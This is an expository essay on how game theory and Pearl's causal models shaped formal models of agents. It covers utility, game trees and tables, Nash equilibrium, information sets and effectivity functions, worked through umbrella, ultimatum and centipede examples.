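# How Pearl's causal models and game theory shaped formal models of agents

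## What a formal model of an agent has to assume

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that chooses, such as a person, a firm, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Economists use such models to study markets, philosophers to study rational choice, and computer scientists to design programs that act on their own. Since 2003, several researchers have built some of these models by combining parts of game theory and Judea Pearl's causal models. Game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established with a 1944 book, starts from players, the plans open to them and the payoffs they receive. The causal models that Pearl, a computer scientist, developed from the 1980s onwards start from variables and the mechanisms that set their values.

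Discussions of agents almost always involve five notions: the actions an agent can take, the observations it receives, the goal it pursues, the time in which all this happens, and the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Formal models can be compared by which of the five they assume and which they define from something else.

In the partially observable Markov decision process, a common textbook set-up described in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), the modeller assumes nearly all of the basic elements. They write down a set of states the world can be in, a set of observations, a set of actions and a number of time steps. At each step the world is in some state that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation that carries partial information about the state and picks an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and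 chance. An action is whatever the modeller put in the action set, time is the step number, and the agent is whatever supplies the rule for picking the next action.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (October 2026) gives a similar working definition. It describes an agent by its goals, a "policy generator" that decides what to do, a memory, and an interface consisting of the available actions and possible observations. The paper calls this a conceptual decomposition and deliberately leaves open what it means to satisfy a goal. The definition is reasonable for an engineer, who built the interface and knows where it is. It is less help to someone who wants to know whether a system that nobody designed this way, such as an animal or a company, contains an agent and where that agent ends.

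### Primitive and derived notions

A notion is *primitive* in a theory if the theory's author uses it without defining it from anything else in the theory, and *derived* if the author defines it from the primitives. For example, if "parent of" and "female" are primitives, then a mother is a female parent, a grandparent is a parent of a parent, and two people are siblings if they share a parent. "Parent of" itself has no definition here, and some term must always be left undefined. *Axiomatic Systems*, a set of course notes on geometry, explains why with an example from the textbook author Wylie, in which someone who looks up a word in a dictionary, then the words in its definition, and so on, ends up back at a word already looked up.

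One can usually choose a theory's primitives in more than one way. The family scheme, for example, could just as well start from "child of". *Axiomatic Theories* (Suppes, 1987) discusses the classic case, geometry. With "point", "between" and "equally distant" as primitives, one can define the line through two points *a* and *b* as the set of points that lie between them or beyond either end. In 1899, David Hilbert took five notions as primitive, including "line", and Mario Pieri used only two, "point" and "motion". All three systems describe Euclidean geometry, so whether a line is basic depends on the axioms one chooses, as does whether an action is basic in a model of an agent.

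To show that a notion cannot be defined from the others in a theory, one can also find two models of the theory that agree on everything except that notion. *Axiomatic Theories* (International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences, 2001) calls this Padoa's principle. For example, two families can have the same number of people and the same pattern of parenthood but differ in who is female, so "female" cannot be defined from "parent of".

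The main reason to derive a notion rather than stipulate it is that a derived notion can be tested. For example, stipulating what an agent observes leaves nothing further to check, but a modeller who defines observation in terms of other things can work out what the agent observes in a particular case, and the answer may be surprising.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent's payoffs can be derived from its preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. They put four conditions on these preferences, which Levine states as follows: the agent can compare any two lotteries; its preferences do not run in a circle; they do not flip abruptly when probabilities change a little; and mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers. Any agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it assigned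 a number to each outcome and maximized the average. These numbers are the payoffs, and they are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. A model built this way assumes preferences over lotteries instead of payoffs. Leonard Savage later derived the agent's probabilities from preferences as well, but he also had to make assumptions. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) lists his starting points as states of the world, consequences, acts (which are functions from states to consequences) and a preference relation over acts.

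### Where the agent stops

One of the five assumptions is a line between the agent and the world. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards), puts this line at the limit of what the agent absolutely controls, not of what it knows. A person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it, and the cube remains part of the environment. Sutton and Barto add that one can draw the line in different places for different purposes.

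Moving the boundary between agent and environment has mathematical consequences. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a learning program with a step that processes its input before the rest of the program sees it. That step can be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. The choice does not change the problem, but it changes the value functions, which record how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation, and the same analysis can yield different performance guarantees. Jiang proposes an analysis that does not depend on where the boundary is drawn.

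*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the point from an agent's boundary to agency itself. It takes four conditions from the literature: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. The paper argues that whether each condition holds depends on a prior choice. The boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables are in the causal model. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "wants 20 degrees". A fixed rule that maps situations to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

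The paper describes its argument as philosophical and acknowledges that it has neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof. It also calls the choices arbitrary, but its examples show only that several choices are possible, and some may be better than others. It mentions usefulness for prediction as one way to choose, but leaves the question open. The case is strongest for the boundary, where Jiang had already done the mathematics. Still, the argument is strong enough that a modeller should either assume the boundary openly or try to derive it.

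### The mathematical tools

A *function* assigns exactly one member of another set to each member of a given set. A price list is a function from goods to prices. A function can also take two inputs, like the table in a road atlas that gives the distance between each pair of towns.

A *partition* divides a set into parts that do not overlap and together cover it. The suits partition a pack of 52 cards into four parts, and the ranks partition it into thirteen. Asking for a card's suit means asking which of the four parts it is in, so a partition can serve as a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats acts, states of the world and outcomes as three partitions of one set of possibilities, so in every possibility the agent performs exactly one act, exactly one state obtains and exactly one outcome follows.

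A *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of values of some variables. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3, rain always wets the pavement, and a cleaning cart wets it on one in ten days without rain. The joint distribution of weather and pavement is four numbers: 0.30 for rain and wet pavement, 0 for rain and dry pavement, 0.07 for no rain and wet pavement, and 0.63 for no rain and dry pavement. From these, someone who sees wet pavement can work out that the probability that it rained is 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81.

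Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them gives you no more information about the other. Suppose a walker's shoes get muddy half the time on a wet pavement and never on a dry one. Rain raises the chance of muddy shoes from 0.05 to 0.5, so the weather and the shoes are related. But if you already know the pavement is wet, the chance is 0.5 whether rain or the cart wetted it.

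A *directed acyclic graph* consists of points and arrows, with no route along the arrows that leads back to where it began. An arrow from weather to pavement and another from pavement to shoes make one. Levine calls such a graph a bookkeeping device for conditional independence: for someone who knows the variables with arrows into a given point, no other variable tells anything more about that point, except those further down the arrows. The joint distribution therefore breaks into a product with one factor per variable. Rain, a wet pavement and muddy shoes together have probability 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15. Three yes-or-no variables in general need seven numbers; this chain needs five. (Pearl's further step was to read each arrow as a mechanism that someone could replace.)

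The ban on loops makes it harder to model agents. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, opens with a chess player whose move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, while the reply depends on the move. Drawing the guess and the reply as separate nodes can break the loop, but the model then treats the guess, which is a belief, as a primitive. The interview is about whether a model can avoid assuming beliefs in this way.

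The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which rain has probability 0.6, carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the payoffs are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Padoa's principle applies again here. The two cases agree on acts, states, probabilities and the ranking of outcomes but differ in the right choice, so those alone cannot define it, and the sizes of the gaps between payoffs also matter.

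### The umbrella case

A similar case, with other numbers, is small enough to write out in most of the frameworks that descend from game theory and from Pearl. A walker is about to set out and decides whether to carry an umbrella. It rains with probability 0.3 and is sunny with probability 0.7, and the umbrella has no effect on the weather. The payoffs are these:

| | Rain (0.3) | Sun (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
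| Umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 |

This example has four outcomes, while the encyclopedia's has three, because this walker minds the rain a little even under an umbrella. Doubling every payoff, or adding 5 to each, would not change the walker's preferences.

The description deliberately doesn't say whether the walker looks out of the window before deciding. Game theorists express the difference by grouping together the positions that a player cannot tell apart, while someone drawing a causal graph adds or leaves out an arrow from the weather to the decision. The two frameworks require different assumptions to state the same fact about the walker.

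### Three grades of influence

Claims that game theory or Pearl's work influenced a later model can rest on different kinds of evidence. The plainest is an *acknowledged source*, an earlier work that the later author names as an origin. In *Cartesian Frames* (2020), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists game theory and Pearl's causality among the "conceptual parents" of his model of agents, along with Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment. Such a statement is good evidence of what an author had in mind, but it does not show how much of the older mathematics is in the new definitions.

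A definition depends formally on earlier work when it contains a *reused formal object*, meaning an older structure. A causal influence diagram, as Levine defines it, is one of Pearl's causal networks with extra nodes for decisions and payoffs, so the definition requires the network regardless of which influences are acknowledged. Such an object can also be missing from an author's stated influences. The central object in Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) is exactly a Chu space, a structure that mathematicians already had and that does not appear in his list of influences.

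The weakest grade is a *parallel*, in which two works share a formal structure but there is no evidence that one drew on the other. In Savage's model, an act and a state together determine a consequence, just as in Garrabrant's model a choice by the agent and a choice by the environment together determine a possible world. Both are functions of two inputs, and one can write either as a table with rows for the agent and columns for everything else. Savage is not among the sources Garrabrant names, and a two-way table is so simple that the similarity alone is poor evidence that Garrabrant drew on Savage.

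## Players, strategies, information and payoffs in classical game theory, 1944–1953

Game theorists use the same kind of two-way table as Savage and Garrabrant, but the columns usually represent another player's choices. A person alone on an island with a fixed stock of goods only has to find the best use for them. A seller bargaining with a buyer has a harder problem, because the result also depends on what the buyer does. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern complained that the economists of the Lausanne School had avoided this difficulty by treating traders like Robinson Crusoes, each facing fixed conditions. They wanted to show that typical economic problems are mathematically identical to suitable games of strategy.

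*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, represented a game as a table of payoffs for each combination of strategies and supplied a theory of payoffs. John Nash added a definition of stable play in 1950 and 1951. Harold Kuhn's *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953) gave the general definition of a game as a tree, extending one that von Neumann had published in 1928.

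### The game as a tree

The *extensive form* of a game is a tree of moves. In a small version of the ultimatum game, for example, two people can share ten coins if they agree on a split. The proposer makes either an even offer of five coins or a low offer of two. The responder sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither person gets anything.

The tree starts where the proposer moves, with one branch for each offer. Each branch leads to a point where the responder moves, with one branch for accepting and one for rejecting. That makes four possible *plays*, or routes from the start to an end. If both people care only about their own coins, the payoffs, with the proposer's first, are (5, 5) if the responder accepts the even split, (8, 2) if she accepts the low offer, and (0, 0) if she rejects either one.

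In Kuhn's definition, each decision point belongs either to a single player or to chance, and the modeller assigns probabilities to the branches at the chance points. The modeller also divides each player's points into *information sets*. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines an information set as a set of decision points that a player cannot tell apart when choosing at any of them.

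The responder above has two information sets with one decision point in each, because she sees the offer. If the proposer sealed the offer in an envelope and she had to answer before opening it, the same two points would form a single information set. She must have the same options at every point in a set, since otherwise she could work out from her options which point she was at. The information sets partition her decision points. The modeller specifies this partition, and the theory does not explain how a player comes to know one thing and not another.

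### From the tree to the table

*Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, defines a *strategy* as a function from a player's information sets to the choices available there. The player has to choose the same action at every point in an information set, which the textbook chapter *Representations of Games* also requires. With this definition, one can turn the ultimatum game into a table in a few steps.

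The proposer has one information set and the responder has two. A strategy picks one action at each of a player's information sets, so the proposer has two strategies, "offer even" and "offer low". The responder has 2 × 2 = 4: accept both offers, accept only the even one, accept only the low one, or reject both. Each pair of strategies leads through the tree to an end, and the payoffs there become the entry for that pair. For example, "offer low" against "accept only even" leads to a low offer and a rejection, so the entry is 0, 0.

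| | Accept both | Accept only even | Accept only low | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer even | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Offer low | 8, 2 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

This table is the *normal form* of the game. Each column is one of the responder's strategies, a complete plan that she could give to a referee before the game starts. The plan covers both possible offers, although she receives and answers only one in any play. With ten possible offers instead of two, she would have 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, strategies. In the sealed-envelope version she would have two, "accept" and "reject".

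A strategy even covers situations that the player's own earlier moves rule out. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, the first player may stop or continue, then the second player may stop or continue, and then the first player chooses again. The first player has four strategies, two of which begin by stopping and differ only in a second choice that will never come up. (If one merges such duplicates, it may be impossible to recover the tree from the table.)

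### Equilibrium

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game directly in table form, as a set of players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A combination is an *equilibrium point*, now called a Nash equilibrium, if no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy.

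The ultimatum table has three equilibria of this kind. In two, the proposer makes the low offer and the responder's strategy is either "accept both" or "accept only low". In the third, the proposer offers the even split and the responder's strategy is to accept only that. The proposer cannot do better, because the responder would reject a low offer and the proposer would get nothing.

The third equilibrium holds only because the responder plans to reject a low offer, which she never has to do. Rejecting one would cost her two coins, so the proposer might well doubt the threat. Nash's definition does not exclude such threats, and later game theorists returned to the game tree to rule them out. The problem doesn't arise in the sealed-envelope version, because the responder cannot make her answer depend on the offer. Accepting is always better for her, so the only equilibrium is a low offer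 that she accepts.

Some tables have no equilibrium unless players can randomize. If two people each show a coin, and one wins when the sides match and the other when they differ, the loser in every cell wants to switch. Nash allowed *mixed strategies*, which are probability distributions over the ordinary (or "pure") strategies, and took the payoff to be the average. He proved that every finite game then has at least one equilibrium. He had already published a two-page version of this result in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), but the 1951 proof is simpler.

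The proof uses a rule for adjusting mixed strategies. If a pure strategy would earn a player more than the current mix does, the rule adds the gain to that strategy's weight, then rescales the player's weights so that they sum to one. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one combination of mixed strategies unchanged. No player can gain by deviating from that combination, because each player uses at least one pure strategy that earns no more than the mix as a whole, and the rule adds nothing to that strategy's weight. If the rule had added weight to any other strategy, rescaling would have reduced this one's share and changed the combination.

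Nash's main example was a simplified poker game with three players and only high and low cards. In its single equilibrium, the first player, when holding a high card, opens the betting only about 31 per cent of the time. Nash found it more convenient to give a probability for each action in each situation than for each whole plan, and he pointed out that two different mixtures of plans can produce exactly the same behaviour. Kuhn's 1953 paper gives the general result that if a player never forgets what he has known or done, every mixture of whole plans has an equivalent set of probabilities for the actions at each information set.

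### The umbrella as a game against nature

The walker with the umbrella is the only player in her game. Osborne (2005) describes the basic model of a single decision-maker as a set of possible actions and a preference relation over them. To include the weather, game theorists add a chance move and call the result a game against nature. Nature has no payoffs, and its moves are not strategic.

In the tree, chance moves first and the walker second, so she has two decision points, one after rain and one after sun. If she cannot see the weather, both points belong to one information set and she has two strategies:

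| Without sight of the weather | Rain (0.3) | Sun (0.7) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 6 | 8 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

She should carry the umbrella. If she can look out of the window first, the two points become separate information sets and she has four strategies:

| With sight of the weather | Rain (0.3) | Sun (0.7) | Expected payoff |
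|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Never carry | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Carry only in rain | 6 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Carry only in sun | 0 | 8 | 5.6 |

Her best strategy is now to carry the umbrella only in rain, and looking out of the window is worth 8.8 − 7.4 = 1.4. She no longer needs the probabilities to choose, because "carry only in rain" is at least as good as every other strategy in both kinds of weather and better than each in at least one. This makes it dominant in the sense of *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature*, which lists several rules for such choices.

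Both tables have the same chance probabilities, the same payoffs for the four outcomes and the same first two rows. The walker's information enters the second table only as two extra rows, and neither table has an entry for an observation. The same four rows could describe a walker who never looks outside but has an umbrella stand that she can set to release the umbrella only in rain or only in sun. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds that one could equally treat "match the rain" and "match the sun" as the basic options and "always carry" as the conditional policy, instead of starting from "always carry" and "never carry" and combining them to get the other two.

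Extra information can never lower a player's best expected payoff in a game against nature, because the player's old strategies remain as rows in the table. It can lower that payoff in a game against other players, who may change their strategies once they know what the player can see.

### Where the payoffs come from

So far the payoffs have been numbers in a table. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to derive them from people's answers to questions. In their example, a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. This ranking doesn't show whether the gap between tea and coffee is larger than the gap between coffee and milk. To find out, one can offer the person a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass equally likely to hold tea or milk. If the person takes the coffee, the gap between coffee and milk is the larger one.

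Lotteries with other probabilities can place an outcome exactly. The walker's worst outcome, rain without an umbrella, gets the value 0, and her best, sun with free hands, gets 10. If she likes carrying the umbrella in the rain exactly as much as a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst, its payoff is 6. If the matching probability of the best outcome for an umbrella in the sun is 0.8, that payoff is 8. Each outcome can then be replaced with the lottery she likes equally well. Carrying the umbrella without looking becomes a 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.74 chance of the best outcome, and leaving it at home becomes a 0.70 chance. On the 0-to-10 scale, these are the 7.4 and 7.0 in the first table.

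The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that this always works for a person whose preferences over lotteries meet the four conditions given earlier. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that the zero and unit can be chosen freely, as they could for temperature before physicists found an absolute zero. They only outlined the proof in 1944 and published it in full as an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

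Preference is therefore a primitive, and the conditions on it are restrictive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concede that a person may sometimes be unable to say which of two things she prefers, and call this a question of fact that deserves study. They also admit that someone might enjoy or dislike gambling itself, which the averaging does not allow for. Probability is a second primitive, since they took probabilities to be long-run frequencies.

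The theorem also gives no basis for comparing the payoffs of different people. The entry 5, 5 in the ultimatum table doesn't mean that the two players are equally pleased, and doubling all of the responder's payoffs wouldn't change the game. For most of their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern nevertheless assumed that everyone pursues money or something like it that players can transfer to each other. Nash thought it unnecessarily restrictive to assume that payoffs can be transferred or even compared, and his definition of equilibrium requires neither.

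### Game forms

Payoffs can also be left out. The rules of an election stay the same even when the voters' preferences change. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, therefore defined a *game form* as a game without utilities attached to its outcomes. It has players, a set of strategies for each, and a function from combinations of strategies to outcomes. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, says this was the first explicit definition of the concept and that game forms are the right way to represent constitutions and other procedures for collective decisions.

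Gibbard used the idea to prove that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences are. It follows that under any nontrivial voting system that doesn't involve chance, some voter will sometimes do better by misrepresenting their preferences. The proof must cover all possible preferences under fixed rules, which is much easier to express when rules and preferences are separate objects.

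Recording outcomes instead of payoffs can also preserve detail. Four cells of the ultimatum table contain the entry 0, 0. In the upper two the responder rejects an even split, and in the lower two a low offer. Writing the play itself in each cell, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger do in their own example, keeps the two rejections distinct. With payoffs alone, a reader can't tell whether two cells match because the same thing happens in both or because the players are indifferent between different outcomes. As a game form, the umbrella case has four outcomes, one for each combination of umbrella and weather, and the form stays the same whether the walker hates or loves getting wet.

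### What makes something a player

To specify a full game, the modeller must supply the players, the moves available to each, their information sets, their preferences and the probabilities of chance events. The theory defines very little else about the players. Nash writes of "players, or positions", and in a game tree a player is whoever moves at certain decision points and has preferences over the outcomes. Chance also moves at some decision points, but the modeller gives it probabilities instead of preferences. The modeller decides before the analysis begins whether something like a thermostat counts as a player or as part of the environment.

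Each decision point belongs to exactly one player, so players cannot overlap or contain one another. This makes organisations awkward to model. A modeller can treat a trade union as one player or its members as separate players, but cannot assign the decision to strike to both the union and its members. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought groups were decisive, and their examples of coalitions include unions and cartels. But a coalition in their theory is a set of players who act together, so the modeller still has to specify the players first.

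The table also has a cell for every combination of strategies, so no player's choice rules out a choice by another. Nash further assumes that all players act independently, without collaborating or communicating, and he tests for equilibrium by changing one player's strategy while holding the others fixed. This is reasonable for two strangers dividing ten coins, but harder to justify for exact copies of each other, since they would never reach the cells in which their choices differ.

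## Recovering information and power from a table of strategies, 1952–2020

A game tree records who moves when and what each player knows at the time. The table that game theorists derive from it contains only plans and payoffs. This raises two questions that return in later models of agents. The first is whether the order of moves and the players' information can be worked out from the table alone, much as Pearl would later try to infer the order of causes from data. If so, information in a game can be derived from the plans and payoffs and doesn't have to be assumed at the start. The second is what a player or group of players can guarantee whatever everyone else does.

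### Trees with the same reduced table

The table of a game often contains duplicate strategies, such as two that differ only in a choice that never comes up. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger call two strategies equivalent if they give every player the same payoffs against every combination of the other players' strategies. Keeping one strategy from each group of equivalents yields the *reduced normal form*.

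In 1952, F. B. Thompson identified four ways to redraw a tree without changing its reduced normal form:

- *Interchange of moves.* If one player moves right after another without seeing what the other did, the two can swap places. In the sealed-envelope version of the ultimatum game, the responder could just as well write down her answer before the proposer makes an offer.
- *Coalescing of moves.* If a player makes two decisions in a row and nothing happens in between, one can merge them into a single decision with more options.
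- *Adding a superfluous move.* One can insert a decision that makes no difference to what follows.
- *Inflation and deflation.* If a player forgets her own earlier move, one can give her the memory back, because her plan fixes that move anyway.

Two trees have the same reduced normal form if and only if steps of this kind lead from one to the other. The payoffs in the walker's four-row table are the same whether she looks out of the window or sets an umbrella stand in advance. If we treat the weather as a second player, the two situations therefore count as the same game under the theorem, and such steps can erase the difference between them.

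Some definitions of rational play nevertheless give different answers for equivalent trees. Suppose Ann can order a takeaway or cook either pasta or fish. If she cooks, Ben goes out to buy wine, knowing that she is cooking but not what. The payoffs, with Ann's first, are these:

| | Red | White |
|---|---|---|
| Takeaway | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Pasta | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Fish | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Ann cooks pasta and Ben buys red wine. In another, Ann orders a takeaway because Ben plans to buy white. But pasta is better for Ann than fish whichever wine Ben buys, so if she cooks at all, he should expect pasta and buy red.

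Reinhard Selten's *subgame perfection* (1965) was meant to exclude such plans. It requires the strategies to be an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the tree, one that starts at a single point and doesn't split anyone's information set. If Ann first decides whether to cook and then what to cook, the part after "cook" is self-contained. Its only equilibrium is pasta with red, so subgame perfection rules out the takeaway equilibrium. But if she picks among all three options at once, the only self-contained part is the whole tree, so subgame perfection allows the takeaway equilibrium. The two trees differ only in whether Ann's moves are coalesced.

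One can conclude either that the tree matters or that the test is faulty. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens (1986) took the second view and argued that a good theory of rational play should depend only on the reduced normal form. An older defence of the table, which Roger Myerson attributed to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that players might as well fix their plans independently before the game begins. *The normal form is not sufficient* disputes the claim that players lose nothing by doing so.

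In Myerson's *proper equilibrium*, players occasionally make mistakes but make worse ones far less often than milder ones. Eric van Damme published a proof in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a table leads to sensible play in every tree with that table, as judged by a standard test called sequential equilibrium. This supports the case for the table. In the example, suppose Ann means to order a takeaway and Ben means to buy white. Cooking pasta by mistake lowers Ann's payoff by 1, and cooking fish lowers it by 2. Her mistakes will therefore mostly be pasta, so Ben should buy red, and the table alone is enough to rule out the takeaway equilibrium.

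The argument is weaker for players who reason less well. Lin and Palfrey (2024) extended the theory of cognitive hierarchies, in which players think ahead to different depths, to games with several moves. They observed that its predictions can differ between games with the same reduced normal form. Battigalli's *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* qualifies and explains this observation. For example, if Ann chooses at random, she orders a takeaway half the time when she decides in two steps, tossing a coin at each, but a third of the time when she picks among all three options in one step.

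### Reading information off the rows

Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) argued in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* that the reduced table preserves much of the information about what the players know, a separate question from whether it is enough to predict rational play. They identified *strategic independence*, a property of information sets and subgames that one can find in the reduced table, and used it to define *normal form information sets*. These let them apply subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium using only the table.

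Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1994), in *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games*, describe normal form information sets as capturing situations in which players can decide "as if they knew their opponents had chosen from a particular subset" of the strategies open to them. On a table this comes down to a test on rows. Choose a subset of the columns and take any two of the player's rows. There must be a row that matches the first inside the subset and the second outside it. The player can then settle what to do inside the subset without changing anything outside it. (The test can also apply to only some of the player's rows, for example those in which she has kept the game going.)

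The walker's table with sight of the weather passes this test, with rain as the subset:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 6 | 8 |
| Never carry | 0 | 10 |
| Carry only in rain | 6 | 10 |
| Carry only in sun | 0 | 8 |

The row that matches "always carry" in rain and "never carry" in sun is "carry only in rain", with payoffs 6 and 10. Swapping the two strategies gives "carry only in sun". The table also has the combined rows for every other pair, so the walker can choose separately for rain and sun. The table for a walker who cannot see the weather has only "always carry" and "never carry", so it fails the test because no row has payoffs 6 and 10. The extra rows are therefore evidence that the walker can see the weather, even though no cell mentions an observation. Garrabrant's later definition of what an agent can observe uses nearly the same test.

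A walker can pass the test without seeing the weather. One walker does so by setting her umbrella stand in advance. Another can't look outside but doesn't mind carrying an umbrella in the sun. Her payoff in rain is 6 if she carries it and 0 if she leaves it, and her payoff in sun is 10 either way. Her choice affects her payoff only in rain, so she can and should decide as if she knew it was raining. A normal form information set records when a player can reason about some cases separately without losing anything. Knowing which case has occurred is only one reason she might be able to do this.

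The 1994 paper also considers the opposite direction, from table to tree. Under its definition, a tree represents a table if, for each normal form information set, the player makes the corresponding choice knowing that the opponents have chosen from the relevant subset. Swinkels and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for such a tree to exist, and an algorithm that finds one whenever it does.

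A contract that takes effect only if Ann and Ben both sign it produces a table that no ordinary tree can fully represent. If Ben refuses, Ann's signature makes no difference, so she can decide as if she knew that he had signed. The same is true for Ben. A tree that represented this table would therefore have to place each person's choice after the other's. An ordinary tree, such as one in which Ann signs first and Ben sees her do it, gives at most one of them the knowledge that the definition requires.

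### A reduced table that fits no tree

The tests on rows depend on ties between payoffs, and some ties are coincidences. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger exclude these by writing plays in the cells instead of payoffs, so that two strategies are equivalent only if they always lead to the same play. The table then also distinguishes the case where the walker looks out the window from the case where she sets her umbrella stand. If she looks outside, there are four plays, and "always carry" and "carry only in rain" lead to the same one when it rains. If she sets the stand first, there are eight, because each of its four settings leads to a different play in each kind of weather.

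With plays in the cells, a new difficulty appears. Their example is the game of stopping or continuing mentioned earlier, a short *centipede game*. If player 1 stops at once, the result is play 1. Otherwise player 2 moves, and stopping gives play 2. If player 2 continues, player 1 moves again and chooses between play 3, by stopping, and play 4, by continuing. Merging player 1's two strategies that begin by stopping gives a reduced table with three rows and two columns:

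| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | play 1 | play 1 |
| Continue, then stop | play 2 | play 3 |
| Continue, then continue | play 2 | play 4 |

Any tree whose full normal form, before duplicates are merged, is this table would need exactly two decision points, one for each player, and one of them would have to come first. Player 2 has two strategies in the table and Player 1 has three. A player with real choices at two separate points would have at least 2 × 2 = 4 strategies, so each player can decide only once.

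Player 1 cannot move first with three options, because only one row of the table, "stop at once", is constant. Player 2 has only one decision point, which can follow only one of the three options. The other two would end the game immediately, so each would lead to the same play whatever player 2's strategy is, and two rows would be constant.

If player 2 instead moves first, with two options, player 1's single decision point can follow only one of them. The other option ends the game whatever player 1's strategy is, so its column must contain a single play. But the left column contains plays 1 and 2, and the right contains plays 1, 3 and 4, so this tree fails too.

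Hiding moves from the players doesn't help. Player 1 could choose at the start between stopping, continuing left and continuing right, with player 2 unable to tell left from right. This gives three rows and two columns, but five plays instead of four, because player 2 stopping after "left" and player 2 stopping after "right" are now different plays. If both players were indifferent between those two plays, the payoff tables would match, but only by coincidence. Having both players choose at the same time and counting each cell as a separate outcome would produce six plays. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger object that this changes the strategic problem and leaves nothing to reason backward from.

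The result is consistent with the theorem about Thompson's transformations, since the centipede tree does have this *reduced* table. The table also preserves the players' information. The last two rows agree if player 2 stops, so player 1 can choose between them as if player 2 had continued. The two columns agree if player 1 stops at once, so player 2 can decide as if player 1 had continued. These are the information sets of the original tree. But someone with only the reduced table doesn't know which duplicates were there before, so they cannot treat the table as the complete list of strategies in some tree.

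### What a player can guarantee

One can also ignore the order of moves and ask only what each player has the power to bring about. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, follows Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg, who used *effectivity functions* in a 1982 paper to study the power of groups of voters. An effectivity function assigns to each group of players, or *coalition*, the sets of outcomes that the group can force. A coalition C is *alpha-effective* for a set X if its members have a joint strategy that brings the outcome into X whatever strategies the other players choose. Garrabrant later called the corresponding sets for an agent "ensurable". If E(C) stands for all the sets that C can force, and o is the function from strategies to outcomes, the definition is

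X ∈ E(C) if and only if there is a σ_C such that, for every σ_{−C}, o(σ_C, σ_{−C}) ∈ X,

where σ_C is a joint strategy for the coalition and σ_{−C} one for everyone else.

The umbrella case can be treated as a game form with four outcomes. If the walker cannot see the weather, she can force the set "umbrella in rain or umbrella in sun" by always carrying the umbrella, which also guarantees that she stays dry. But she cannot force the set "umbrella in rain or free hands in sun", because each of her two strategies fails in one kind of weather. A walker who looks outside first can force this set. The definition does not mention her payoffs, and Pauly stresses that it concerns what groups can achieve, independently of what they want. He concedes that predicting what they will do also requires knowing their preferences.

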